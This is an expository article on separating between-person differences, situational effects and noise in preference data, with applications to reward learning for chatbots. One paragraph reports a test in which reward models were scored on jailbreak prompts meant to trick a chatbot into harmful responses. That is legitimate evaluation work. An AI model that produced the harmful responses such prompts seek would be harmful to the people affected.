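# Differences between people and differences between situations in preference data

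## How choices vary with the person, the situation and chance

Preference data are records of which options people chose, such as a train over a bus, one electricity contract over three others, or one chatbot answer over another. Economists use them to estimate demand, psychologists to study judgement, and AI developers to train language models. The choices in a dataset rarely all agree, partly because people differ, partly because the situations in which they choose differ, and partly because of chance. Anyone who wants to predict or satisfy a person's next choice needs at least a rough idea of how much each contributes.

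Ana and Ben both use a chatbot. Ana always wants short answers, while Ben wants short answers at work and long ones in the evening, when he is studying for an exam. Averaged over the week, Ben likes long answers more than Ana does. This is *between-person heterogeneity*, meaning lasting differences among people in the rewards or tastes that drive their choices. The change in Ben's taste between work and studying is *within-person context dependence*, a change in one person's rewards or tastes from one situation to another. Studying changes Ben's taste but not Ana's, which is a *person-by-context interaction*, in which a situation shifts different people's preferences by different amounts or in opposite directions.

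Suppose Ana sees the same two answers to the same question twice, in the same office and the same mood, and picks the short one on Monday and the long one on Tuesday. *Choice noise* is the variation that remains when the same person faces the same options in the same situation, and a *replicate* is a repeat of this kind. Real logs seldom contain replicates, and they often omit the user's name and the time of day. *Hidden context* is any unrecorded factor that affects a choice, including who made it.

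### From choices to rewards

A reward function assigns a number to each option, higher for options a person likes better. For a chatbot one can write it r(x, y), where x is the user's prompt and y the answer. Nobody observes r directly, so a learner has to infer it from comparisons, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

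$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two options have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. An option with a reward advantage of 2 has an 88% chance, and one with an advantage of 4 has a 98% chance. The model therefore includes choice noise, which matters most when the rewards are close. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. To fit the model, the learner searches for the reward function r that makes the observed choices most probable.

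This is the standard reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model against a reward learned from human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the standard form assumes one preference mechanism for all annotators. If half the annotators strongly prefer the long answer and half strongly prefer the short one, the best single r gives both answers the same reward, just as it would if no annotator had a preference.

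One common fix multiplies the reward difference by a reliability number for each annotator, so that careful annotators follow the shared reward closely and careless ones choose nearly at random. Liu and colleagues call this restrictive, because the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. A positive reliability number also cannot represent two people with opposite preferences, because it changes how closely each person follows the shared ranking but never reverses that ranking.

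Mixed logit can. It starts from ordinary logit, which extends Bradley–Terry to any number of options. Describe each option j by a list of attributes x_j (price, length, tone) and let a vector of taste coefficients β say how much each attribute counts. The probability of choosing option i is then

$$L(i \mid \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta' x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta' x_j}}$$

With two options this is Bradley–Terry again, with β′x as the reward. Mixed logit replaces the single β with a distribution of βs. Train (2012), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, uses anglers choosing among fishing sites as an example: some like a campground at the site because they can stay overnight, and others dislike it. One coefficient for "campground" would average the two groups into something near indifference. A distribution with weight on both sides of zero keeps them apart. The choice probability becomes an average of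 logit probabilities over that distribution:

$$P(i) = \int L(i \mid \beta)\, g(\beta)\, d\beta$$

If g puts all its weight on a few values of β, the integral becomes a sum over types, and the result is a latent class model.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate as closely as one likes the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximise a utility with random components. They therefore suggest that the random coefficients may represent differences of taste in a population, or that the whole model may be only a flexible approximation to the choice probabilities. So a good fit does not establish that the people in the data have different lasting tastes.

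### Splitting a taste into five terms

To separate the sources of variation, index the taste coefficient by person n and occasion t, and write c for the situation that holds on that occasion:

$$\beta_{nt} = \mu + a_n + b_c + g_{nc} + e_{nt}$$

The population mean μ is the average taste over all people and situations. The person term a_n is how far person n is from that mean, averaged over situations, and its spread across people is between-person heterogeneity. The shared context term b_c is the shift that situation c produces in the average person. The interaction g_nc is the additional shift specific to person n in that situation. The remainder e_nt is whatever is left on a single occasion. Each of the last four terms averages to zero, and if they are also uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the taste.

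The first two terms are the ordinary mixed logit. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, write each coefficient as a population value plus a random deviation for the person. They do this because the same unobserved life experiences and preferences affect a person's successive choices, so those choices are bound to be correlated. The context and interaction terms extend this idea from who is choosing to where and when they choose.

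Suppose β, the reward of a long answer minus the reward of a short one, is −2 for Ana in every situation. For Ben, it is −2 at work and +2 when he studies.

| User and situation | Taste for length | Mean | Person | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, at work | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ana, studying | −2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben, at work | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben, studying | +2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

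The person, context and interaction terms are all the same size, although only one cell in the story is unusual, Ben in the evening. The interaction exactly cancels the shared context term for Ana and doubles it for Ben, so neither person's change in taste equals the shared term. How much a person's taste depends on context is always determined by the context term and the interaction together. An analyst who reports only the shared term will understate how much some people change and overstate how much others do.

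Logit already includes a separate random error for every option. The remainder e_nt is a random shift in the taste itself, for instance a day on which Ana has more patience than usual. A true replicate would redraw both, so both count as choice noise. In practice, e_nt also includes the effects of unrecorded context. If the log records "studying" but not that the exam is tomorrow, the effect of the exam becomes part of e_nt and looks like chance, so how much of a dataset counts as noise depends on how finely the situations are described.

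### Two likelihoods under the name "mixture"

A mixture model is one in which each unit of data comes from one of several reward functions. The unit may be a person, an episode or a single choice, and papers do not always make clear which. Suppose there are K types of reward function, type k with share π_k and tastes β_k, and let y_nt be the choice of person n on occasion t. The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to all the observed choices. For the person-level mixture it is

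$$\prod_n \; \sum_k \pi_k \prod_t L(y_{nt} \mid \beta_k)$$

and for the choice-level mixture it is

$$\prod_n \prod_t \; \sum_k \pi_k \, L(y_{nt} \mid \beta_k)$$

The two mixtures differ only in where the sum over types appears. In the person-level mixture, the sum is outside the product over a person's choices, so each person gets one type and keeps it in every situation. In the choice-level mixture, the sum is inside the product, so each choice gets a new type, drawn independently with the same odds for everybody. Taking an episode as the unit gives an intermediate model, in which the type lasts for one conversation or one demonstration and may then change.

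Suppose half the weight is on a type that picks the long answer 90% of the time and half on a type that picks it 10% of the time, and someone makes two choices. Under the person-level mixture, where the person keeps one type for both choices, the probability of two long answers is ½(0.9 × 0.9) + ½(0.1 × 0.1), or 41%. Under the choice-level mixture, where the type is drawn again for each choice, it is 25%. The probability that the two choices match is 82% under the person-level mixture and 50% under the choice-level mixture. After one long answer, the probability that the next is also long rises from 50% to 82% under the person-level mixture but stays at 50% under the choice-level mixture. With only one choice from each person, the two formulas are identical, so pooled data of this kind cannot distinguish them.

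The econometric literature on repeated choices mostly uses the person-level form. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, applied it to a survey in which householders each chose 8 to 12 times among four hypothetical electricity suppliers. They integrated over tastes (the continuous version of the sum) outside the product of one customer's choice probabilities, and used each customer's answers to narrow down that customer's tastes. In a simulation with known tastes, observing ten choices reduced the remaining variance in a coefficient from 1 to 0.33 for an illustrative customer. On the survey data, forecasts of a held-back last choice were far more accurate when they used the customer's earlier choices than when they used only the population distribution.

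That gain shows that something about the customer persisted from the early questions to the last one, but not how long it lasted after that. Revelt and Train assume that a customer's tastes stay fixed across choices, and they defend the assumption by noting that respondents answered all the questions in one sitting. This is reasonable for their purpose, but data from one sitting cannot distinguish a lifelong taste from one that lasted only that afternoon. The person term in a one-session study may well include some effects of the situation.

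Neither mixture describes Ben very well. The person-level mixture treats him as either a short-answer user or a long-answer user, and the choice-level mixture lets him alternate, but only at random. A context-conditional model, whose reward function takes the situation as an input, can capture his switch from short answers at work to long ones when studying. If it has no input for the person, it will predict the same switch for Ana. One can combine the two approaches by making each type in the mixture a context-conditional reward function, so that "short at work, long when studying" is a type. This requires many more parameters, and data in which the same people appear in several situations.

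### Stable tastes and constructed preferences

The choice of model reflects an older disagreement about what a preference is. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as things that "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and explaining differences in behaviour by prices and incomes, broadly understood. In their best-known example, someone who hears a lot of good music comes to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. They argue that listening builds skill, so each hour of listening yields more appreciation. This lowers the effective price of appreciation while the underlying utility function stays the same.

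Economists often cite the paper for the claim that preferences are stable over time, but Stigler and Becker deny just as firmly that preferences differ between people. A follower of theirs would say that Ana and Ben want the same thing, perhaps understanding per minute, but that Ben's time is scarcer at work and Ana already knows the subject. This view is an odd ancestor for mixture models, because McFadden and Train keep the assumption that people's tastes are in place before they meet their options but let those tastes vary across people. The pure Stigler–Becker position is closer in form to a context-conditional model with one reward function for everybody and a very detailed description of circumstances, including skills.

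They acknowledged that the thesis of stable tastes cannot be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. Part of the dispute is over description, since any change in behaviour can be described as a new utility function or as a new input to an old one. For a system that learns rewards, the choice of description does no harm when the new input is in the data. When the input is missing, the system cannot use an explanation based on stable tastes and an unobserved circumstance.

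Psychologists had meanwhile collected evidence against another assumption of the classical picture, that the method of asking does not affect the answer. Slovic reviewed two decades of this evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, players chose between two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, players priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had just chosen the safer bet, the figure was 87%. For this pair, knowing which bet a player chose barely helped predict which one the player would price higher.

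In the decomposition, this lopsided pattern looks like a large shared context term, where the context is the method of asking. Asking for a price draws attention to the amounts of money and pushes nearly everyone the same way. Random error does not explain such a one-sided shift. A later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that nearly two-thirds of such reversals happened because people overpriced the long shot, and only a tenth came from circular preferences.

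Slovic concludes that people often have no master list of preferences and build an answer on the spot. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue the same for consumers, whose limited capacity to process information leads them to use different strategies for different tasks. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and he reports that preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. After a thousand answers, Ben's taste in answer length may be quite settled. He is more likely to construct a preference on the spot when he compares two long essays about a subject he has never studied, and the layout of the comparison screen could be part of the context that shapes it.

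### What a reward learner gets wrong

If Ana and Ben, in the invented example, each make half their choices at work and half while studying, together they pick the long answer 31% of the time. A learner that fits one reward for everyone and every situation estimates a reward difference of about −0.8, which matches neither person's preference in either situation, so it gives Ben short answers all evening.

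A model that conditions only on the person estimates Ana's preferences correctly but treats Ben as indifferent, when he has a strong preference in both of his situations. A model that conditions only on the situation estimates preferences at work correctly but treats people who are studying as indifferent, when one of them strongly prefers short answers and the other strongly prefers long ones. The two models fit the combined choices equally well, so overall fit gives no reason to prefer either.

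These errors are worse when data are scarce. If the system has data on Ben only from the evenings and attributes his choices to the person, it will conclude that he likes long answers and give him unwanted ones at work. If most of the students in its data resemble Ben and it attributes their choices to the situation, it will give Ana long answers she doesn't want. If it mistakes noise for taste, its profiles will reflect accidents, such as the Tuesday when Ana happened to pick the long answer. The opposite mistake, treating taste as noise, is harder to notice. A learner with one shared reward and a reliability score for each annotator will tend to rate people with minority tastes as careless and give their answers less weight.

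If the variation is within people, a system that recognises the situation can give Ben short answers by day and long ones by night without making anyone else worse off. If it is between people and the system must behave the same way for all of them, some will lose out, and someone has to decide whose reward counts. Liu and colleagues treat this as the central statistical challenge of varied feedback. They argue that before fitting a richer model, the analyst must decide whether to estimate an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or some robust aggregate of them all.

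## What a pooled dataset can and cannot show

A company that trains a chatbot often has thousands of comparisons but no record of which came from the same user. These are *pooled data*, meaning choices from many people analysed without linking those made by the same person. Suppose the company shows each of a thousand randomly chosen users one short and one long answer, and 60% choose the short one.

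Two very different populations would produce a 60% share for the short answer. In world A, 60% of people always choose the short answer and the other 40% always choose the long one. In world B, everyone chooses the short answer with probability 60%. The number of short choices in a random sample follows the same binomial distribution in both worlds, so even a million comparisons would only give a more exact estimate of the 60%, without showing which world produced it. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, uses the same 60% split to warn economists against reading choice shares as if one typical person had produced them.

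A Bradley–Terry model gives the short answer a reward advantage of about 0.4 in both worlds. That value accurately describes each person's preferences in world B, but nobody's in world A. If the company gives everyone short answers, it disappoints the same 40% of users every time in world A, and every user about 40% of the time in world B.

World B could arise in two ways. People's choices could be noisy, or people could have firm preferences that depend on something the log omits, such as whether they are at work, which happens to be true on 60% of occasions. Repeated choices by the same people can distinguish world A from world B, but distinguishing the two explanations of world B requires repeated choices by the same person in the same known situation.

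### Recording the prompt

Now suppose the log also records the prompt. Coding prompts make up 60% of the log and essay prompts 40%. The short answer wins on every coding prompt and the long answer wins on every essay prompt.

In world C, everyone prefers short answers to coding prompts and long answers to essay prompts. In world D, some people prefer short answers and others prefer long ones, whatever the prompt, but in this log all the coding prompts happen to come from the first group and all the essay prompts from the second. Both worlds give the same joint distribution of prompt and choice, so no analysis of the log can distinguish them. A context-conditional model predicts every choice correctly in either world, but in world D it does so because the prompt indicates which group the person belongs to. The same is true of mixture models in which the weight on each reward function depends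 on the prompt.

The difference matters when a programmer asks for help with an essay. In world C she wants a long answer, and in world D she still wants a short one. The company could find out which world it is in by picking users without regard to what they normally ask, randomly assigning each one a coding or an essay prompt, and recording which answer they choose.

| Share choosing the short answer | World C | World D |
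|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts in the log | 100% | 100% |
| Essay prompts in the log | 0% | 0% |
| Coding prompts assigned at random | 100% | 60% |
| Essay prompts assigned at random | 0% | 60% |

The experiment needs only one choice from each person and no names. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike on average, so any difference between their choices beyond sampling error comes from the prompt. Pooled data can therefore show the average effect of a recorded context if the context was assigned at random. In an ordinary log, users choose their own prompts, so the difference between choices on coding and essay prompts mixes the effect of the prompt with differences between the people who write each kind.

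An average effect can hide person-by-context interactions that cancel out. A 60% preference for short answers on both code and essay prompts fits world D, where nobody's taste changes. It also fits a population in which 40% want short answers only for code, 40% only for essays, and 20% for both. In that population, the type of prompt reverses the taste of 80% of people, but the reversals offset each other in the average.

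When the average effect isn't zero, it sets a minimum on the share of people whose choice changes with the prompt. Suppose 80% choose short answers for code and 30% for essays, and each person's choice in each situation is fixed. The two shares add up to 110%, so at least 10% of people must choose short answers for both, and at most 30% can. Between 50% and 90% of people therefore change their choice with the prompt. Limits on the overlap between two groups, given only their sizes, are called Fréchet bounds. They also determine how far a pooled dataset can show that the people in it have stable preferences.

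### When changeable people look like people with fixed tastes

Economists often explain pooled choices with a random utility model, in which each person has a fixed ranking of the options and the choice shares reflect how common each ranking is. In *Irrational Random Utility Models*, Caliari and Petri (2024) ask when the same shares could come from a population in which nobody has a fixed ranking.

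One example is a restaurant that serves chicken, steak and sometimes frogs' legs. In one population, half the diners prefer chicken to steak and steak to frogs' legs, and the other half prefer steak to chicken and chicken to frogs' legs. A second population has two kinds of diner, both of whom switch depending on the menu. The first kind takes chicken when the only alternative is steak, but takes steak when frogs' legs are also available. The second kind does the opposite. Luce and Raiffa described the first kind in 1957, and the usual explanation is that the diner takes frogs' legs on the menu as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to cook steak well.

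| Menu | Chicken lover | Steak lover | Switches to steak | Switches to chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak, frogs' legs | chicken | steak | steak | chicken |
| Chicken, steak | chicken | steak | chicken | steak |
| Chicken, frogs' legs | chicken | chicken | chicken | chicken |
| Steak, frogs' legs | steak | steak | steak | steak |

If half the diners are of each kind, the switchers produce exactly the same shares on every menu as the people with fixed rankings. Yet the situation, here the other dishes on the menu, reverses the switchers' choice between chicken and steak. An analyst who sees only the shares will find a random utility model that fits perfectly and may conclude that tastes differ between people but that each person's tastes never change.

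A small change in the shares breaks the equivalence in this example. Suppose that 51% of diners are chicken lovers and 49% are steak lovers. Then 51% choose chicken from the full menu and 51% choose chicken over steak, so at least 2% do both. Since nobody chooses frogs' legs, those diners behave on all four menus like people with a fixed ranking. The pooled shares therefore prove that some diners are consistent, but not which ones.

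Caliari and Petri turn this reasoning into a general test. Let P be any ranking and K the number of menus. Leave out the menu that contains only P's two lowest options, and add up the shares of people who choose P's favourite from each of the others. A population without any fixed rankings can reproduce the data if and only if, for every P,

$$\sum_{A} \rho(c_P(A), A) \le K - 2$$

where c_P(A) is P's favourite on menu A and ρ is the share of people who choose it. The sum covers K − 1 menus, and a person with no fixed ranking must depart from P on at least one of them, so the average number of agreements with P cannot exceed K − 2. The restaurant has four menus. For the chicken lovers' ranking, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1, exactly at the limit of 2. With 51% chicken lovers it is 2.02.

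The more people's rankings differ, the easier it is to explain the pooled data without fixed rankings. If people hold one of two opposite rankings (chicken, steak, frogs' legs or the reverse), such an explanation exists whenever each ranking belongs to between one third and two thirds of them. An explanation without fixed rankings always exists when no ranking belongs to more than a quarter of the people. Caliari and Petri also show that data from a logit model, which gives every ranking a positive probability, are always compatible with at least some people being inconsistent.

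These results show what is possible but give little evidence about what is likely. The disguise in the restaurant depends on a person-by-context interaction, with switches in one direction balancing switches in the other. The Las Vegas gamblers in Slovic's review almost all moved in the same direction when the question changed from a choice to a price, and a one-sided shift like that does not cancel out.

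In *Non-rationalizable Individuals, Stochastic Rationalizability, and Sampling*, Im and Rehbeck (2021) find a stricter limit in a simpler setting with two goods and two sets of prices. Suppose the goods are tea and coffee. Tea costs twice as much as coffee in the first week, and coffee costs twice as much as tea in the second. Everyone has the same amount of money to spend in both weeks. Suppose also that 90% of people buy more of whichever good is cheaper, and 10% buy more of whichever is more expensive. No preference over baskets of tea and coffee can explain the 10%. Each week they could have afforded the basket they buy in the other week, with money left over, so their purchases imply that they prefer each basket to the other.

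In the pooled data, 90% of people buy mostly coffee in the first week and 10% do in the second. A population of perfectly consistent people would give the same figures if 80% bought whichever good was cheaper, 10% always bought mostly coffee and 10% always bought mostly tea. An analyst who read the data this way would wrongly infer that there were two small groups with lasting tastes.

If nobody buys the one basket that uses up the budget at both sets of prices, the data look consistent whenever buyers of the more expensive good do not outnumber buyers of the cheaper good. Up to half the population can therefore be inconsistent while the data still look consistent. In the extreme case of an even split, everyone changes basket when prices change, but the shares are 50% in both weeks. The shares would be the same if half the people always preferred tea and half always preferred coffee, regardless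 of price.

Unlike in the restaurant, a population made up entirely of inconsistent people cannot pass as consistent here, because with only two budgets they all err in the same direction and only consistent shoppers can offset them. But larger samples don't make inconsistent shoppers in a mixed population easier to detect. Im and Rehbeck considered a case where one person in nine buys the more expensive good and four in nine buy the cheaper one. They calculated that consistent preferences could explain the data 96% of the time with 10 people sampled in each week, and practically always with 100, because larger samples come closer to population shares that already look consistent. Looking at each person's two purchases together would reveal the inconsistent shoppers, but a researcher who tests only the weekly shares doesn't use that information, even when it is available.

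### When people with fixed tastes look inconsistent

Pooling can also create an inconsistency that no individual has. For example, a dataset might combine three groups of equal size. Members of the first group rank A above B above C, members of the second rank B above C above A, and members of the third rank C above A above B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and only one third prefer A to C. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each person's ranking is consistent and never changes. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

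A model that assigns one reward to each option cannot reproduce circular preferences. A Bradley–Terry model fitted with equal weight on the three pairs gives A, B and C the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every comparison. An analyst who noticed the circle might suspect that people use different standards when they compare A with B and when they compare A with C, but could not establish this from the shares alone.

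Si studies a milder version of this confusion. Many choice models, including Bradley–Terry, give each option a single utility and assume that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their two utilities. Under these models, if people choose A over B and B over C more than half the time, they should choose A over C even more often. A mixture of people with different tastes can break this rule, but researchers who see it broken may conclude instead that some pairs are hard to compare, which makes choices between them noisier.

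In an experiment on snack foods by Clithero, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If all three snacks sat on a single scale, the last figure should be above 84%. Si shows that differences between people can explain the lower figure, without any special difficulty in comparing KitKat with fruit snacks. Suppose that, from best to worst, 58% of people rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks; 3% rank them KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's; 23% rank them fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's; and 16% rank them fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat. These four groups would produce all three percentages even if everyone always chose the snack they ranked higher.

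However, differences between people cannot explain every pattern. Suppose 90% choose A over B, 90% choose B over C and 60% choose A over C. If everyone has a fixed ranking, at least 80% of people must hold both of the first two preferences and therefore prefer A to C, so 60% is too low. Si proves that the pattern is still impossible when individuals choose with some noise, as long as each person's choice probabilities follow a single utility scale. A pooled dataset with these shares would be evidence that something besides differences in taste affected the choices.

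Si works out every combination of shares that some mixture of consistent people could generate, then tests whether the observed shares are further from these than sampling error would explain. In the snack experiment and another on judgements of image similarity, differences between people accounted for more of the real data than variable difficulty did, even though they fit fewer sets of randomly generated data. This is a good reason not to infer difficulty from these shares, but it does not establish that the participants had the tastes in the mixture, since other mixtures and mechanisms could fit as well.

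### The Borda count

A reward learner has to produce an answer even when the data cannot show why people disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) derive this answer in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They write the utility of an option as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion the annotator was told to use, or random error in judgement. The learner's data include the options but not z, so they reflect an average over z, the probability p(a, b) that a wins a comparison with b.

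The *Borda count* of an option is its average probability of winning against the available options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard Bradley–Terry learner ranks options in the same order as their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a learner that can assign any reward to any option. Borda count is a voting rule, so when z is the annotator's identity, the learner in effect combines annotators' preferences the way that rule combines votes.

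Their illustration is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but the learner ranks it lower because it loses 80% of the comparisons, and comparisons don't record how strongly users prefer an answer.

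The calculation would be the same if z were a situation. Suppose every student finds the grant information a slight nuisance on 80% of occasions and badly needs it on the other 20%, when an application is due. The win rates and the learned ranking stay the same. The company ought to find out who is asking if the difference is between students, but whether an application is due if it is between occasions. The theorem does not help the company choose, because the learner receives only the pooled probabilities.

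The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds an independent random error to each option's utility, with the same well-behaved distribution for every option. This assumption suits ordinary choice noise but fits poorly when a hidden difference affects some options much more than others, as income affects the value of information about a grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

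*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, an equally common type strongly prefers short ones, and a third type slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries tie for the highest average reward, but medium-length summaries have the highest Borda count, even though nobody strongly prefers them.

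The Borda count also depends on which options developers choose to compare. In another example, two equally common types of user disagree about two answers. Raising the frequency of a third answer in the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the learned ranking of the original two, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards they estimated for groups of respondents. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These comparisons were simulated from survey answers, so they show that realistic disagreement can produce the effect but don't measure how often it happens in chatbot training.

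### A distribution of rewards for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to detect hidden context by learning a distribution of rewards for each option in place of a single number. They call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, each option a has a mean reward μ_a and a standard deviation s_a, and the model predicts

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

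where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution signals that people, or occasions, disagree about the option. Another version divides the range of rewards into steps and learns a probability for each. From either one can calculate r², the share of the variation in reward that the visible features of the options explain. Hidden context accounts for the rest.

They tested the method on a public dataset of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic, in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and half which was less harmful. The learner's data did not include which criterion applied. The version with the normal distribution gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the two combined. The version with steps gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the missing criterion, but their values differ so much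 that 1 − r² is hard to read as a definite share of variance.

The distributions helped with safety. The researchers collected jailbreak prompts, meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. The version with steps did so 13% of the time when the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its reward distribution, a cautious rule that lowers the scores of responses on which the two criteria disagree. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

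The method can show that a response is contentious, which was enough for this purpose, but not why. In this dataset the contention came from the instructions, which are part of the situation, but raters with lasting differences in how much they mind harm could have produced the same labels and the same r². The formula also treats the rewards of a and b as independent draws, but in a real comparison the same person in the same mood judges both.

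Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate distribution for each item loses what they call persistent annotator identity. Suppose half the users value A and B at 1 and C at 0, and the other half value A and B at 0 and C at 1. Each item then has the same distribution, half zeros and half ones. A robot that goes through A then B gives one group a total of 2 and the other nothing, while a robot that goes through B then C gives everyone 1. The item distributions cannot distinguish the unfair route from the fair one, because they do not record that the people who like A also like B.

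Pooled data can't show whether the first route is unfair. If the zeros and ones reflect moods that change independently from one step to the next, everyone can expect a total of 1 on either route, but if they reflect lasting tastes, half the users always get nothing on the first. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore learn a set of reward functions, each covering all the items. Their supporting theorem assumes that preferences are noiseless and that members of a group rank everything alike. If the data don't identify users, one person's two moods could look like two such groups.

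They limit the objection to tasks with several steps and accept that it does not arise when a language model's answer is judged on its own. That is fair for spotting a risky response. But someone who uses a chatbot all week receives a sequence of answers, and Monday's choice is a useful guide to what to offer on Tuesday only if the preference behind it lasts.

### The missing variance

Shirali and colleagues give the limit of anonymous data its most precise form. They assume that users belong to types, each with its own fixed reward function, and ask how much the types disagree about a pair of answers. The quantity of interest is the variance, across users, of the difference in reward between answer 2 and answer 1:

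$$V(x, y_1, y_2) = \mathrm{Var}_u\big[\,r(x, y_2; u) - r(x, y_1; u)\,\big]$$

Their Proposition 5.2 states that no M-estimator can estimate V consistently without information about the annotators. An M-estimator chooses the value that minimises the total loss over the data points. Maximum likelihood is an example, and most practical learning methods are M-estimators. A consistent estimator approaches the true value as the data grow. The proof also assumes that the two answers in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution, and that a random user supplies each label.

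The argument is short. Let ℓ be the loss on a single comparison, whatever form the designer gives it. With unlimited data, the average loss on a pair of answers becomes

$$\bar p\;\ell(y_1, y_2; V) + (1 - \bar p)\;\ell(y_2, y_1; V)$$

where p̄ is the probability that a random user prefers answer 2. The users enter this expression only through p̄. Two populations with the same average probability for every pair will therefore lead to the same estimate of V, however much their members disagree.

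Another proof in the paper gives a concrete example. Two types of user are equally common. One prefers a certain answer with probability 2/3 + τ and the other with probability 2/3 − τ, so the pooled share is two thirds for any τ. When τ is zero, all users give the answer a reward advantage of 0.69, and the variance is zero. When τ is 0.3, one type prefers the answer 97% of the time and the other 37% of the time. Their reward advantages are 3.37 and −0.55, which average 1.41 and have a variance of about 3.8. The average reward advantage has doubled and the two types now favor different answers, but the pooled share is still two thirds.

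For a related reason, no fixed amount of anonymous data is enough to learn the ranking by average reward. Suppose everyone's rewards in a population are multiplied by 100, and people who are indifferent to everything are added until the original population makes up only 1% of users. The average rewards stay the same, but nearly every comparison is now a coin toss. Larger multiples, with proportionally more indifferent people, bring the data as close to pure chance as we like.

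The proposition also applies to distributional preference learning, which minimises a loss over anonymous comparisons and so must return the same distributions for any two populations with the same pooled probabilities. The spreads it estimates depend on both the data and the assumed shape of the reward distributions. Analysts can sometimes learn more by making stronger assumptions, and Shirali and colleagues allow that such assumptions might make it possible to identify types of annotator in anonymous data. Even then, the spread could reflect differences between people or between occasions, unless the analyst assumes, as Shirali and colleagues do, that each user's reward function is fixed. They ask for only a little more information, a record of which pairs of labels came from the same person, which makes it possible to estimate the variance approximately.

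## What repeated choices by the same person identify

Suppose the company keeps its users' names and offers each of them the same short and long answers twice. It then has *panel data*, meaning several choices from each identified person, and can tell world A from world B. In world A everyone picks the same answer both times, while in world B 48% of people switch. Most real populations fall in between, and the covariance of a person's two choices measures where each population falls.

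Let Y₁ equal 1 if a person picks the short answer the first time and 0 otherwise, define Y₂ in the same way for the second time, and let p_n be person n's probability of picking the short answer. Assume that the two choices are independent given p_n, so that someone who knew p_n couldn't predict the second choice any better by looking at the first. Person n then picks the short answer twice with probability p_n². Averaging over people gives

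$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = E[p_n^2] - (E[p_n])^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p_n)$$

The covariance of two choices by the same person equals the between-person variance of the choice probability.

If half the users pick the short answer 90% of the time and half pick it 30% of the time, the mean probability is 0.6. Each user's probability is 0.3 away from the mean, so the between-person variance is 0.09. A 0-or-1 choice with a mean of 0.6 has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The *intraclass correlation*, the share of total variance that lies between people, is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. The other 0.15 is variance within people. Two choices by the same person differ with probability 2 × 0.15, or 0.3, so they agree 70% of the time, compared with 100% in world A and 52% in world B.

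The company can learn this without knowing much about any individual. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) illustrates the problem with a large collection of coins, each flipped twice. If about a quarter of the coins land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and half land once each way, then nearly all the coins must be fair, even though two flips give almost no information about any single coin.

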